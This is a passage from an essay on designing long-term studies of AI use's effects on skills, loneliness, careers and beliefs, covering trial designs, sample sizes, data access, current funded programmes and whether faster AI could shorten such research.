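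To study longer delays, ONSET Mobile has a second part, in which the researchers will repeatedly test more than 40,000 British children online without telling anyone when to get a phone. They plan to analyse the data to imitate a trial. For instance, they could compare children who get a phone at ten with similar children who don't have one yet. This comparison could be misleading because families make the decision themselves, but researchers can check it against the trial. If both produce similar estimates for a six-month delay, the estimate for a three-year delay deserves more confidence. The same design would suit studies of chatbots, because parents who would never keep a child away from AI altogether might agree to wait six months.

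Deactivation experiments, like the one in which ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely, show what happens when someone gives up AI now. That may differ from the effect of years of use, since a programmer who has lost a skill over ten years won't recover it in two weeks. Partial bans may attract families who would refuse a full one. Another trial funded by the Huo Family Foundation will test both kinds by assigning 1,500 British 11- to 14-year-olds to spend 21 days without a smartphone or social media, to give them up only for the last hour before bed, or to carry on as usual.

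In an encouragement design, researchers try to influence people's AI use but leave the decision to them. Say they give a random half of a panel free AI subscriptions and training. As a result, 70% of that half use AI regularly, compared with 50% of the others. If the first half then score 0.02 standard deviations lower on a test without AI, the difference must come from the 20% whose behaviour changed, so the effect on those people is about

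$$\frac{0.02}{0.70 - 0.50} = 0.1$$

standard deviations. This calculation assumes that the offer puts nobody off AI and affects scores only by changing how many people use it. The result also applies only to people whom a free subscription can sway. But nobody has to go without AI, so researchers could keep up the encouragement for years.

Researchers can also randomise how people use a technology. Amy Orben's team at Cambridge plans to use an app to change, at random times, the social media design that adolescents see, and then ask about their mood and self-control. Similarly, a chatbot could give hints to a random half of the students in a panel and full answers to the rest. Such a trial can't show what life without AI would be like. It can show which kind of AI is better to grow up with, which may be more useful to know by 2036.

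Organisations that plan to introduce AI anyway can do it in stages. If an education authority gives an AI tutor to ten of its forty schools each year, in random order, researchers can compare schools with and without the tutor in the same year. Other changes that year should affect both groups about equally. A staggered rollout also captures effects on people who never use the tutor, for example if teachers change the homework for everyone. The comparison ends when the last ten schools get the tutor, three years after the first. The Polish colonoscopy centres would have provided much better evidence if they had introduced AI at different, randomly chosen times.

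In a natural experiment, a law, an accident or someone else's decision creates a similar comparison. *Smartphones and children's mental health* (Veramendi, 2026) uses a community's joint effort to delay children's smartphones. If some American states barred children from companion chatbots and others didn't, researchers could compare how children's friendships changed on either side of a state border. The main difficulty is that states may pass such laws because their children are already doing badly, or may pass them alongside other measures. A panel study that was running in both places before the law would show whether the two groups of children were already changing in different ways.

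### AI use in 2026 and in 2032

Even a perfect comparison of people who use AI with people who don't would be hard to interpret, because AI keeps changing. In 2026, a student might spend an hour asking AI thirty questions about an essay. By 2032, she might get a month's coursework from an agent with one instruction. Her hours of AI use would fall even though she was doing less of the thinking herself.

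Rohrer and Murayama discuss a similar problem with obesity. People can lose weight by dieting, exercising or having a leg amputated, and each would affect their lifespan differently, so it isn't clear what "the effect of weight" means. Researchers who follow AI use for ten years should record specific habits, such as letting AI write a first draft or asking it to explain a mistake. Those descriptions should still make sense in 2032, even if the products have changed completely.

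Broad categories also hide how long people have been exposed. *Is there a right age for a first smartphone?* (In Touch with Science, 2026) describes a review in which Jonas Dano and colleagues examined 75 studies and found too little evidence to recommend an age. Many of the studies compared children who had a phone with children who didn't, so a child who had got one last week counted the same as a child who had owned one for years. Together, the studies examined 98 outcomes, but only 13 more than twice. AI researchers could avoid that by agreeing on a few shared tests early on.

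Survey questions about AI use can go out of date within a year. Suh and colleagues asked about five AI platforms in 2024 and thirteen in 2025, and also changed the answer scale, so they could not tell whether the same people were using AI more. Researchers running a long panel can keep a few general questions unchanged and add new ones at each wave. When they have to replace a question, they can ask both versions in one wave to see how the answers compare.

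Researchers also need to record which model people used, because a company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. With dated records of model versions, they can check whether an effect began when a more flattering or more capable model arrived, and they can avoid averaging over very different systems.

The outcome measure is easier to hold constant than the exposure to AI. If people write an essay by hand in a supervised room in 2026 and again in 2032, it doesn't matter how much AI has improved in between. Researchers should use different questions of the same difficulty each time so that nobody can memorise the answers. They should also test new people of the same age at each wave, because if returning participants do better than the newcomers, practice at taking the test may be part of the reason.

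Tests that people take without AI can't show whether they have become better or worse at working with it. To measure that, researchers could store a copy of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and have people use the same copy in 2026 and 2032. If they catch fewer of its mistakes in 2032, the people have changed, because the model is the same. Some might do worse only because the old model is unfamiliar by then, so a short practice session before each test would help reduce this effect.

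### Usage logs and self-reports

People often estimate their own technology use badly. If their estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with their actual use, and the errors are random, a true correlation of 0.10 between AI use and loneliness will appear as 0.05. A study would need about four times as many people to detect it. But the errors may not be random, since someone who worries about her chatbot use may notice it more than someone who doesn't.

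Usage logs avoid much of this. In the TECHWISE study, which the Huo Family Foundation also supports, researchers track about 1,200 young people a year, recording their smartphone use minute by minute for three months at a time. Chat logs could also show what people asked, which model answered and whether they requested a hint or a full solution.

Logs are also incomplete. A person who moves from ChatGPT to Claude will seem to have stopped using AI if researchers see only her ChatGPT account. Logs can mix together the use of family members who share an account, and chatbot logs miss AI use through search engines and office software. Even accurate times can mislead when people do several things at once. Some of METR's programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

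Logs also don't show what happens away from the screen. A student who asks for a full solution may copy it or spend the evening working out why it is right. The best approach is to use logs to measure how much people use AI and see what they ask it, and to use short questions to find out why they asked and what they did with the answer.

Chat logs are also among the most private records people have. They can include medical worries, work secrets and details about friends who never agreed to take part. To protect people, software on participants' own devices could sort each conversation into categories and send only the categories to researchers. But categories chosen in 2026 may miss what turns out to matter in 2032. Participants could keep encrypted copies of the original conversations and decide later whether researchers may analyse them again.

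AI companies already hold many of these records, but they choose what to share, and some of the findings could hurt their business. Brookings' *The train has left the station* argues that good policy will depend on giving independent researchers access to the necessary data, as it has with social media. A ten-year study also needs lasting access, but a company may delete old chats, change its export format or close, so researchers should collect participants' data at every wave and store them independently. They should also compare people who share their logs with those who refuse, since they may have more to hide or care more about privacy.

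### How many people to enrol

The sample-size formula from the first section becomes simpler when researchers measure the effect in standard deviations. Let $d$ be the effect of AI use on a person who uses it, and let $c$ be the difference between the groups in the share of people who use it. For the same 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{(c\,d)^2}$$

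people. If everyone in one group uses AI and nobody in the other does, $c$ is 1, and detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per group.

A ten-year study needs that many people at the end, so it has to start with more. Of the 429 adolescents with heart disease, only 337 were still available after 27 months, a loss of about 10% a year. At that rate, about 35% of a panel would remain after ten years ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), so researchers would have to enrol about 4,500 people per group.

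| Difference between groups in AI use | Difference in outcome | People per group after ten years | People per group to enrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 0.10 | 1,570 | 4,500 |
| 50 percentage points | 0.05 | 6,280 | 18,000 |
| 20 percentage points | 0.02 | 39,250 | 112,600 |

Halving the difference in use quadruples the number of people needed, because the expected difference in outcome also halves. Getting people to stick to their assigned group can therefore save more money than anything else in the design. The last row corresponds to the encouragement design with free subscriptions, which only a government or a very large company could afford to run for ten years.

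A good baseline measurement reduces the number of people a study needs. If people's scores at the start have a correlation of 0.7 with their scores at the end, adjusting for them roughly halves the sample sizes in the table. Studies that assign whole schools rather than individual pupils need more pupils, because those at the same school tend to resemble each other. If 5% of the variation in scores lies between schools and researchers test 100 pupils in each, they need about six times as many.

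Long studies with few participants can easily miss real effects. Suh and colleagues found no significant effect of five weeks of assigned chatbot conversations on loneliness, dependence or several other outcomes a year later. But they compared 69 people with 45, so they could reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation.

Enrolling more people makes up for the numbers lost to attrition, but not for the bias that arises when those who leave differ from those who stay. Of the 35 people who did not answer Suh and colleagues' follow-up survey, 74% had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who answered. The people who dropped out were also younger and more impulsive. If AI seriously harmed a fifth of a panel, and 15% of the harmed members left each year compared with 10% of the others, harmed members would make up only about 12% of those remaining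 after ten years, regardless of the panel's initial size.

Researchers can reduce dropout by paying participants properly, keeping the tests short and asking at the start for relatives' contact details. They can also ask permission to use school, tax and health records, which would cover participants who later stop answering. If many still leave, searching hard for a random sample of them is better than making a small effort to reach them all. For example, if 3,000 people have left, researchers could pick 300 at random, visit them at home and count each one they test as ten.

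## Which long studies of AI use are under way?

Most of the announced long studies of AI use are still plans. The longest, the AI Century Study, would follow American families for 100 years, but its organisers had not reported enrolling anyone by mid-October 2026. Other funders are paying for smaller projects on children and teenagers, and Anthropic has let three outside research groups analyse its users' conversations. None of these efforts follows organisations as they hand decisions to AI.

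### The AI Century Study

The American Institutes for Research (AIR), which began Project Talent in 1960, announced the AI Century Study in March 2026. Its researchers plan to start with children growing up with AI, along with their families, and return to them at regular intervals. According to AIR's *The AI Century Study*, they will use surveys, interviews and, where appropriate, school, job and health records. They want to know how AI use relates to learning, health, work and civic life.

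Gaya Dowling, who had led ABCD since it began in 2015, took charge in October. When the American Institutes for Research (AIR) announced her appointment, it still wrote about participants and data collection in the future tense, so enrolment had probably not begun. AIR's announcements don't give a sample size, budget or starting age.

A child who is five in 2027 would be 105 when the study ended, so much of the later data would have to come from younger generations. The study would also have to run for longer than AIR, founded in 1946, has existed. At ABCD's cost of roughly $4,300 per child per year, following 10,000 children for a century would cost $4.3 billion. Surveys are much cheaper than ABCD's brain scans, but AIR will still need outside funding. It is making the first investment itself and hopes for support from foundations, governments, universities and possibly companies. It promises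 to be open about who pays and to protect the study's independence.

AIR plans to publish findings as it goes, so nobody has to wait a century for results. The more urgent problem is measuring children before they use AI. A child who was six when AIR announced the study will be nine in 2029, and 36% of American nine-year-olds had already used a chatbot in 2026. If AIR enrols her only then, it may never learn what she was like before she used AI. It could recruit younger children instead, but by then AI will have changed more of their schools and their parents' habits.

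AIR has also ruled out experiments, so its researchers will only observe how much AI children use. They plan to recruit in places with very different access to technology, which should give them some children who use little AI. But places with limited internet access tend to be poorer or more remote, and children there may do worse at school for reasons unrelated to AI.

There are reasonable arguments for only observing families. Parents may be more willing to stay in a study that never asks them to change anything, and an experiment could disturb the habits researchers want to record. AIR could keep most of these advantages by inviting a few hundred families to join separate trials.

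### Smaller grants for research on young people

In January 2026 the Huo Family Foundation awarded 20 grants worth $17.6 million for research on digital technology and young people in Britain and the United States. Judging by the project summaries, only two study AI use directly. ONSET Mobile, the trial that delays some children's first smartphones, will examine AI use alongside social media for 24 months. In the other, Amanda Haskins at the University of California, San Diego, will have primary-age children explore museum exhibits while wearing eye trackers. She wants to know whether asking a chatbot questions makes them more or less curious.

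Several of the other grants fund fairly long studies of social media, games or phones. Researchers in Birmingham, for example, will follow 525 adolescents for three years to see how digital habits affect their social skills. Another three-year study, DigiPulse, will use an app to record how 750 children in Britain, Brazil and Kenya use their phones. Adding questions about chatbots to these studies would cost far less than recruiting the children again, and many of the children probably don't use AI heavily yet.

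The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds research in English schools, plans to spend up to £2.5 million on a programme devoted to AI, according to its *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI*. It expected work to begin in late 2026, with first findings in 2027. In its tender, *The impact of Generative AI (GenAI) on learning and cognition* (2026), EEF asks for studies of 13- to 15-year-olds who use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and warns that purely correlational studies are unlikely to be chosen.

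The EEF sets no minimum study length, but it encourages researchers to track pupils after an experiment ends to see whether short-term gains disappear or turn into losses. It accepts that this follow-up will be less tightly controlled because pupils will use AI anyway. England's national exams, called GCSEs, already provide a useful long-term test. Pupils who join an experiment at 13 will sit them at about 16, mostly in supervised halls without AI. The EEF worries that a long study would be difficult for pupils in their exam year, but researchers could ask permission to look up the results without testing anyone again. The main weakness is that both groups may have used chatbots so much by then that a few weeks of different treatment no longer matters.

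OpenAI is offering $5 million for research on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17, particularly their social and emotional development. Each project can receive up to $1 million, and OpenAI promised applicants a decision by 13 November (*Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026). Winners must report on their progress in the first quarter of 2027.

*The Experiment Already Running* (SmarterArticles, 2026) argues that this timetable suits a survey better than a cohort study, because a team could spend half of the four months before its first report waiting for ethical approval. That seems too harsh, since the company asks for early findings only where appropriate and applicants propose their own completion dates. Money is a tighter limit, because at ABCD's prices $1 million would pay for about 23 children over ten years. With the same money, an online panel that cost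 $100 per person per year could follow 1,000 teenagers for ten years, but only if somebody else paid the researchers' salaries.

Many researchers want to do this work. OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications when it offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, according to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025).

Anthropic is planning a study of young people because 18- to 24-year-olds lost the most confidence in their own capabilities during its six-month panel. HuffPost Greece reports that the largest drop was on the statement "I am gaining new skills and knowledge", so they may have felt that they were learning more slowly rather than getting worse. In interviews, 25% of this age group said a skill had deteriorated since they began using AI, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

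Diario TI reports that the new study will include young people who don't use Claude, which would give Anthropic the comparison group its panel lacked. But someone who doesn't use Claude may well use ChatGPT. Only about a third of Americans under 30 never use a chatbot, so Anthropic will have to ask about every AI product and seek out people who use none.

| Study or programme | Participants | Length | Design | Money | Stage |
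|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Century Study | American children and their families | 100 years | Observational | Not announced | No enrolment reported by October 2026 |
| ONSET Mobile | British children | 24 months | Trial of later smartphones, plus a larger cohort | Part of Huo's $17.6m | Funded in January 2026 |
| Haskins's museum study | Primary-age children | Not announced | Eye tracking and learning tests | Part of Huo's $17.6m | Funded in January 2026 |
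| EEF programme | Pupils aged 13–15 in England | Applicants propose it | Mostly experiments | Up to £2.5m | Work due to start in late 2026 |
| OpenAI grants | Teenagers aged 13–17 | Applicants propose it | Any | $5m | Decisions due by 13 November 2026 |
| Anthropic's next study | Young people with and without Claude | Not reported | Comparison of users and non-users | Not reported | In preparation |

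AIR also has six shorter studies of AI in American schools, running from 2025 through 2027. AIR says they will examine how schools use AI and how to get the most benefit from it, which is useful for teachers to know but is a separate question from how AI affects pupils over many years.

### Asking about AI in studies that already exist

To get a baseline from before ChatGPT, researchers have to use studies that were already running. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study is one of the best candidates. Its participants are now about 17 to 20, and many took tests of attention and memory years before they could have used a chatbot. Researchers could compare the changes since childhood in participants who now rely heavily on AI with the changes in those who don't.

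To do that, they need to know how the participants use AI. ABCD Study's *Novel Technologies* lists the technology measures in one of the study's data releases. These include questionnaires about screen time, records of phone use and data from activity trackers, but none named for AI. ABCD Study's *Changelog* (2026), which covers releases up to 11 November 2026, doesn't mention an AI questionnaire either. The screen-time questionnaire may contain a question or two about chatbots, and published data lag behind what researchers currently ask. Phone records might show how long someone spent in a chatbot app, but not whether she asked it to explain her homework or to do it.

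Household panels such as Britain's Understanding Society and the German Socio-Economic Panel survey the same households every year. The most useful questions about AI for studying slow effects are when people started using it and which tasks they now hand over to it. New members of Understanding Society already answer questions about when they got their first job and about past relationships. A similar question about when they began using AI at work would provide the date that Humlum and Vestergaard lacked in Denmark. People's memories of dates are unreliable, but few people have more than four years of chatbot use to remember.

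General surveys tend not to ask how AI use affects people over time. ARK's *Northern Ireland Life and Times Survey 2025* asked people whether they had heard of AI, how they used it, whether they had taken any training in it and how much they expected to need to know about it for work. These questions are useful for describing public familiarity with AI in one year, but a person could give the same answers for ten years while losing the ability to write a report without AI.

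Birth cohorts have the cleanest baseline because babies don't use chatbots, but researchers have to wait years to study the children's own AI use. A child born in 2026 will turn nine in 2035. In the meantime, researchers can ask how parents use AI, such as whether they consult it when the child is ill or use it to tell bedtime stories.

Anthropic surveys Claude users about their work every month and combines the answers with usage data. The survey may reveal changes in jobs before official statistics do. However, Anthropic invites a new random group each month, so the survey is a repeated cross-section and does not follow the same people over time. Inviting even a tenth of the respondents back every year would make part of it a panel.

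### When AI companies pay or hold the data

AI companies hold detailed usage records and can afford long studies, but they have the most to lose if a study finds harm. Their data can still be valuable, as video game companies' play records were.

Anthropic (2026) has tested a way to share such data without handing over private conversations. In spring 2026 it let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each study about 250,000 conversations. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The researcher sees only broad categories and the percentage of conversations in each. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted.

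The contracts let Anthropic review the researchers' work for privacy breaches, confidential information, inaccuracies, and material that would help people misuse Claude. Otherwise, the researchers could publish whatever they found, even if it was inconvenient for the company. Anthropic also released the aggregate data and had Imperial College London audit its privacy protections.

The researchers still depended on Anthropic. Anthropic says its legal and privacy staff approved the set-up of each study before it ran. A less scrupulous company could use the right to review accuracy to dispute an unwelcome result. More seriously, nobody outside the company could read the conversations to check Claude's answers. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied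 to Claude's users.

The pilot also cannot show long-term effects, because each group received a separate sample of conversations from April and May and did not follow individual users. Anthropic describes the process as slow and labour-intensive, and has not decided how far to expand it. The company could also end access after a bad result, which is another reason for researchers to collect records directly from participants.

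The main risk with grants is bias in what gets studied and published. OpenAI strongly encourages researchers to publish but doesn't require it. A panel of its own experts and advisers chooses the winners and may prefer projects that involve ChatGPT. SmarterArticles points out that the call doesn't require researchers to register their plans in advance, so it's easier for them to change the main outcome after seeing the data. It also objects that OpenAI chose the questions. Asking which safeguards help teenagers is less threatening to OpenAI than asking whether a 15-year-old should use a chatbot for companionship at all.

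Even honest researchers can leave a misleading record if they don't have to publish their results. Suppose OpenAI pays for ten equally good studies, and five find harm. If the teams publish all five studies that found no harm but only two of those that did, readers will see evidence of harm in two out of seven studies instead of five out of ten.

In OpenAI's favour, its criteria reward projects that can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings suit AI companies, and the call gives it no right to approve papers before publication. Much of this research might not happen without company money. The Huo Family Foundation, which favours no AI company, spent most of its $17.6 million on other technologies. On balance, company grants are worth having, but OpenAI could make the results much more credible by requiring researchers to register their plans and publish their results.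 Better still, companies could pay into a fund and let an independent body choose the studies. Data access is a harder problem than funding, because researchers can look for other funders but can get ChatGPT's records only from OpenAI.

### Which effects has anyone followed for more than a year?

Researchers know most about careers over several years, because governments and payroll companies already keep employment records. For skills, the only AI studies known to have lasted that long followed doctors who look for polyps. The longest studies of loneliness and problematic use reach about a year. Nobody has followed the same people's beliefs, or the same organisations' decisions, for that long, and none of the new programmes focuses on either. The AI Century Study may eventually cover beliefs as part of civic life. It is much less likely to detect when organisations come to depend on AI for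 decisions, such as a benefits office that can no longer decide claims without it.

| Kind of effect | Longest evidence so far | Longer than a year? | Planned or funded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or never-acquired skills | Three years for doctors in Japan; 45 days for students | Only for doctors | EEF programme, AI Century Study |
| Dependence on AI for beliefs | Two months after a conversation about a conspiracy theory | No | Possibly the AI Century Study |
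| Attachment and loneliness | About a year, in a four-wave survey and in a follow-up to a five-week trial | Not clearly | ONSET Mobile, OpenAI grants, Anthropic's next study |
| Altered careers | More than three years of American payroll records; two years of Danish registers after ChatGPT's release | Yes, but with little information on how each person uses AI | Updates to the same records, AI Century Study |
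| Gradual delegation | About five months of records from users of a coding agent; no panel of organisations | No | None of the programmes above |

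## Could AI-assisted researchers answer these questions later?

Filling the gaps in this research will be slow and expensive. If AI will soon do research far faster than people can, it might make sense to wait.

That is a good reason to postpone much of the analysis, but not the measurements, because even the best researcher in 2035 won't be able to test someone as she was in 2027.

### The case for waiting

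AI already does some kinds of research very quickly. *The 100x Research Institution* describes how Claude replicated and extended a study of postal voting in under an hour, for about $10. The original study had taken months. A doctoral student then did the same update by hand and compared the results. Claude had correctly dated the change in voting rules for 29 of 30 Californian counties, and the figures it collected correlated with the student's at more than 0.999. But it missed some races and documented its work poorly.

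If AI keeps improving, research done now may turn out to be wasted effort. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI soon speeds up drug discovery dramatically, the search helps only until then, because AI will go on to find far more drugs.

But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems should not be left to later AI. A problem may arise before AI can solve it. The opportunity to deal with it may close early, as when countries agree on rules for a new weapon that then last for decades. Work may also have to begin years before anyone needs the result. Their examples are negotiating treaties and training people, which even very capable AI might not speed up much.

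They don't discuss cohort studies, so applying these conditions to one is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. Schools and employers are already deciding how to use AI, and the opportunity to test people before they use it heavily is closing. A study of slow effects also necessarily takes a long time.

### An eight-year follow-up takes eight years

Serial time is calendar time that must pass in sequence and cannot be shortened by adding researchers or computing power. The argument that long studies can't wait for better AI has three premises:

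1. Some effects of AI use take years to appear in people.
2. Researchers can't observe an effect until it has appeared, so they have to wait those years.
3. If nobody measures people before they use AI heavily, later researchers can't recover that baseline.

If all three are true, a study that starts later will usually finish later, and with a worse baseline, however capable the researchers are.

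Suppose a study needs one year of design, eight years of follow-up and one year of analysis. If AI makes the design and the analysis $k$ times faster, the study takes

$$T = 8 + \frac{2}{k}$$

years. With $k = 100$ that is 8.02 years, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't bring it below eight. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part used to take.

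Real projects have other delays. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that biomedical researchers typically wait 12 to 18 months for a grant and can spend years recruiting participants. Funders and ethics boards could choose to work faster, but more capable AI won't make them do so.

The table compares three ways to run the ten-year study, assuming that from the start of 2032 AI can do the design and analysis 100 times faster.

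| Plan | Baseline taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start in 2027 and never use the faster AI | Start of 2028 | Start of 2037 |
| Wait for the faster AI, then start | Start of 2032 | Start of 2040 |
| Start in 2027 and have the faster AI do the analysis | Start of 2028 | Start of 2036 |

Waiting would beat the first plan only if the faster AI arrived within about two years. It would beat the third only if it arrived within one. (Whether anyone would still need the answer in 2036 is a separate question, which depends partly on how soon AI transforms society.)

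Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), expects AI to greatly speed up biology, but he lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. The first four apply to a cohort study. Children grow up at a fixed speed, data are missing if no one collected a baseline, lives are hard to predict, and researchers can't force families to give up AI. Amodei says that studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades.

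But he adds that intelligence can get round many of these limits over time. For example, AI might develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. So it is worth checking whether researchers could get round any of the three premises.

### Larger doses and larger samples

Researchers could try to detect an effect sooner by studying people who use AI very heavily. Someone who uses it for eight hours a day gets as many hours in one year as someone who uses it for half an hour a day gets in sixteen. One year of heavy use could stand in for sixteen years of light use only if the effect depended solely on total hours. After that year, the heavy user hasn't aged sixteen years, changed jobs several times or had sixteen years to forget skills she no longer practises.

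Researchers could also detect an effect sooner by testing more people. A trial with 1,570 people per group can detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, according to the sample-size formula used earlier. That difference is 1.5% of the average score in the example from the first section. If AI use lowered skill by 2% a year, the trial could detect the loss after about nine months.

That would be well worth knowing, but it wouldn't show how large the loss would become. In the earlier model of forgetting, a person who forgets 20% of a skill each year and leaves a tenth of her practice to AI loses 2% in the first year. So does a person who forgets 2% a year and leaves all of her practice to AI. After forty years, the first has lost 10% of the skill and the second 55%.

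### Records that already exist

The third premise is too strong for anything already written down. *Cognitive Function in Childhood and Lifetime Cognitive Change* compared older people's well-being with ability tests they had taken at school at age 11. Members of one British cohort, born in 1946, answered the well-being questions at about age 64.

Later tools can also extract more from old material. *Large language models predict cognition and education* applied language models to essays that members of a British cohort had written as children. Together with teachers' assessments and genetic data, the essays accounted for 38% of the variation in how much education people had completed by age 33. Their parents' education alone accounted for 12%. Nobody could have done this analysis when the children wrote the essays, but it was possible later because somebody kept them.

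Old records don't always contain what researchers want, though. *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (2026) used essays from the British cohort born in 1958 to predict symptoms of depression twelve years later. No language model working from the essays alone predicted these symptoms as well as six ordinary facts recorded about each child, and adding the essays to those facts didn't detectably improve the predictions. The data licence ruled out the largest commercial models, which might do better, but no model will find many clues to later depression in a short school essay if it contains few.

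The most valuable existing records for studying AI use are probably chat logs and school results. A model in 2035 will presumably classify old chats better than one can today, but the chats still won't show what someone could have done alone. Homework used to be some evidence of that, but ChatGPT may have written part of an essay that a pupil did at home in 2026. Exams taken without AI are better evidence, but a mark won't show whether a pupil gives up sooner, believes whatever a chatbot tells her or has anyone to talk to.

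AI could also help researchers find natural experiments in old records. For example, a model could find every state law on children's chatbots in a day and compare exam results before and after each one. But as *The 100x Research Institution* points out, "No amount of computational power can manufacture new natural experiments." Researchers also need a record of the outcome. Claude could redo the voting study in an hour because counties had changed their rules at different times and officials had counted the votes. Chatbots' effect on children's friendships would be harder to study this way because nobody routinely records how many friends children have.

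The third premise is also too strong when applied to people who haven't been born yet, since researchers can enrol a new birth cohort at any time. But they can't later collect a baseline for people who are growing up or working now, or for schools and workplaces that have barely adopted AI.

### Predicting the long term from the short term

Doctors often judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because finding out how long patients live would take years. An early measurement that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction of the later outcome.

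They tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which had been randomly offered to some people and not others in the late 1980s. The programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 11.7 percentage points over the first eighteen months, but by an average of 6.4 points over nine years. Anyone who assumed the early gain would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%.

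Athey and colleagues instead took data on 13,725 people from three other Californian sites. They used these to work out how people's jobs, earnings and welfare payments in the first eighteen months predicted their employment over nine years. If $\Delta_j$ is the programme's effect on early outcome $j$ in Riverside, and $\gamma_j$ is how strongly that outcome predicts long-term employment at the other sites, the estimated long-term effect is

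$$\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Delta_j.$$

This gave 6.1 points, very close to the true figure, from eighteen months of Riverside data instead of nine years.

The method depends on two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that the programme affects long-term employment only through the early outcomes researchers measured. Comparability means that early outcomes predict later ones in the same way in both sets of data. In this case the estimate was good even though a test suggested that comparability didn't hold exactly. But without assuming surrogacy, Athey and colleagues could only place the effect between a fall of 18.6 points and a rise of 12.4. Without assuming comparability, the range was from a fall of 7.6 to a rise of 19.4.

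Comparability is the main problem for studies of AI. Suppose that before AI, new programmers who were 10 points behind their peers after one year had narrowed the gap to 2 points after ten, through practice. A surrogate index based on their data would predict that programmers who fall 10 points behind because of AI will also end up 2 points behind. But if these programmers keep using AI instead of practicing, they may never catch up.

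To avoid this, researchers need data on people who have already used AI for many years, which the first long cohort could provide. Researchers could then use its results to predict the long-term effects of newer AI products from short trials, at least while people use them in similar ways. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogate indices that have worked in several studies. A library for AI use would need at least one study that measured the actual long-term outcomes.

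### Simulated participants

If AI could imitate people well enough, researchers might simulate ten years of AI use in an afternoon. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. In the latest version of the study, Claude used each person's interview and survey answers to predict their answers to other questions, and was right 72.8% of the time. Always picking the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later.

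That is impressive, but the simulations were much worse at other things. They predicted people's choices in games played for money no better than guessing the average choice. Across five experiments, the simulated effect was typically about 4.9 times the real one, which would make a real effect of 0.1 standard deviations look like almost 0.5.

Park and colleagues also tested whether a simulation matched people at about the time of their interviews, but a long study has to measure how people change. Simulated people can appear to change when they haven't. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that when real people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, 8.1% of answers switched sides. With existing simulation methods, 14.9% to 18.1% of simulated answers did. A new method reduced this to 7.4%, so this fault seems fixable.

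Predicting real change over many years is harder. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, gave language models people's answers to an American panel study that began in 1986 and had the models predict the same people's answers in 2019. The best model was right 65% of the time. Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy by five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power, and that it would level off at about 77%.

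The first estimate is less discouraging than it sounds. According to Forethought, computing power for notable training runs grows about 4.5 times a year, and at that rate it would increase a thousandfold in under five years. The models tested were also fairly small and lacked the extra training that makes current models good at reasoning. The 77% ceiling is a rough extrapolation, and better models may well exceed it.

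Newer models still have trouble with change over time. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four of them how people in 40 countries would answer questions about their values. The models placed most countries close to their latest survey results, but on average their answers best matched surveys from 4.5 to 7 years earlier. In countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced between 45% and 68% of the change. They usually missed it when a country's values had reversed direction. Simulated people with the same lag would resemble people from before ChatGPT's release.

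Simulations improve when they have better data on how people have changed. In *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026), predictions of changing values improved by up to about a third when models received information on past values and events. A model's existing knowledge can add surprisingly little. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) estimates that this knowledge is worth about as much as data on 20 real people for predicting Americans' wages, and data on about 600 for predicting who owns a home.

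No training data yet include people who have used modern AI for ten years. A very capable model might still make a good forecast from short trials and what psychologists know about forgetting, but researchers would need results from people who had used AI that long to check the forecast's accuracy. In the meantime, they can use simulations to test questionnaires and find confusing questions before real participants see them.

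### Which parts can wait

Analyzing data, searching for natural experiments and classifying old chats can all wait, as long as somebody keeps the material. Much of the research on careers can wait too, because governments already record jobs and pay. But researchers should soon ask people when they began using AI at work.

Researchers can't put off testing what people can do without AI, asking them whom they turn to for company and how they decide what to believe, or recording how an organisation's staff make decisions, because few existing records show these things. A trial that randomly delays children's access to AI has to begin before they get it.

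The first tests don't have to be perfect. If researchers keep the handwritten essays and recordings as well as the scores, later AI can mark the originals again in ways nobody has thought of yet. Researchers also need participants' permission for this and a way to contact them again. An AI system in 2036 could analyse 10,000 essays from 2027 in minutes, but only if people wrote them by hand in 2027 and researchers kept them.

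## Is a ten-year study worth funding when action could be taken now?

A government worried about AI could act now instead of paying for the measurements that can't wait. America's two largest school districts acted in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), New York City blocked AI for roughly 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade (about age 14), and Los Angeles suspended its use on school devices for the 2026–27 school year.

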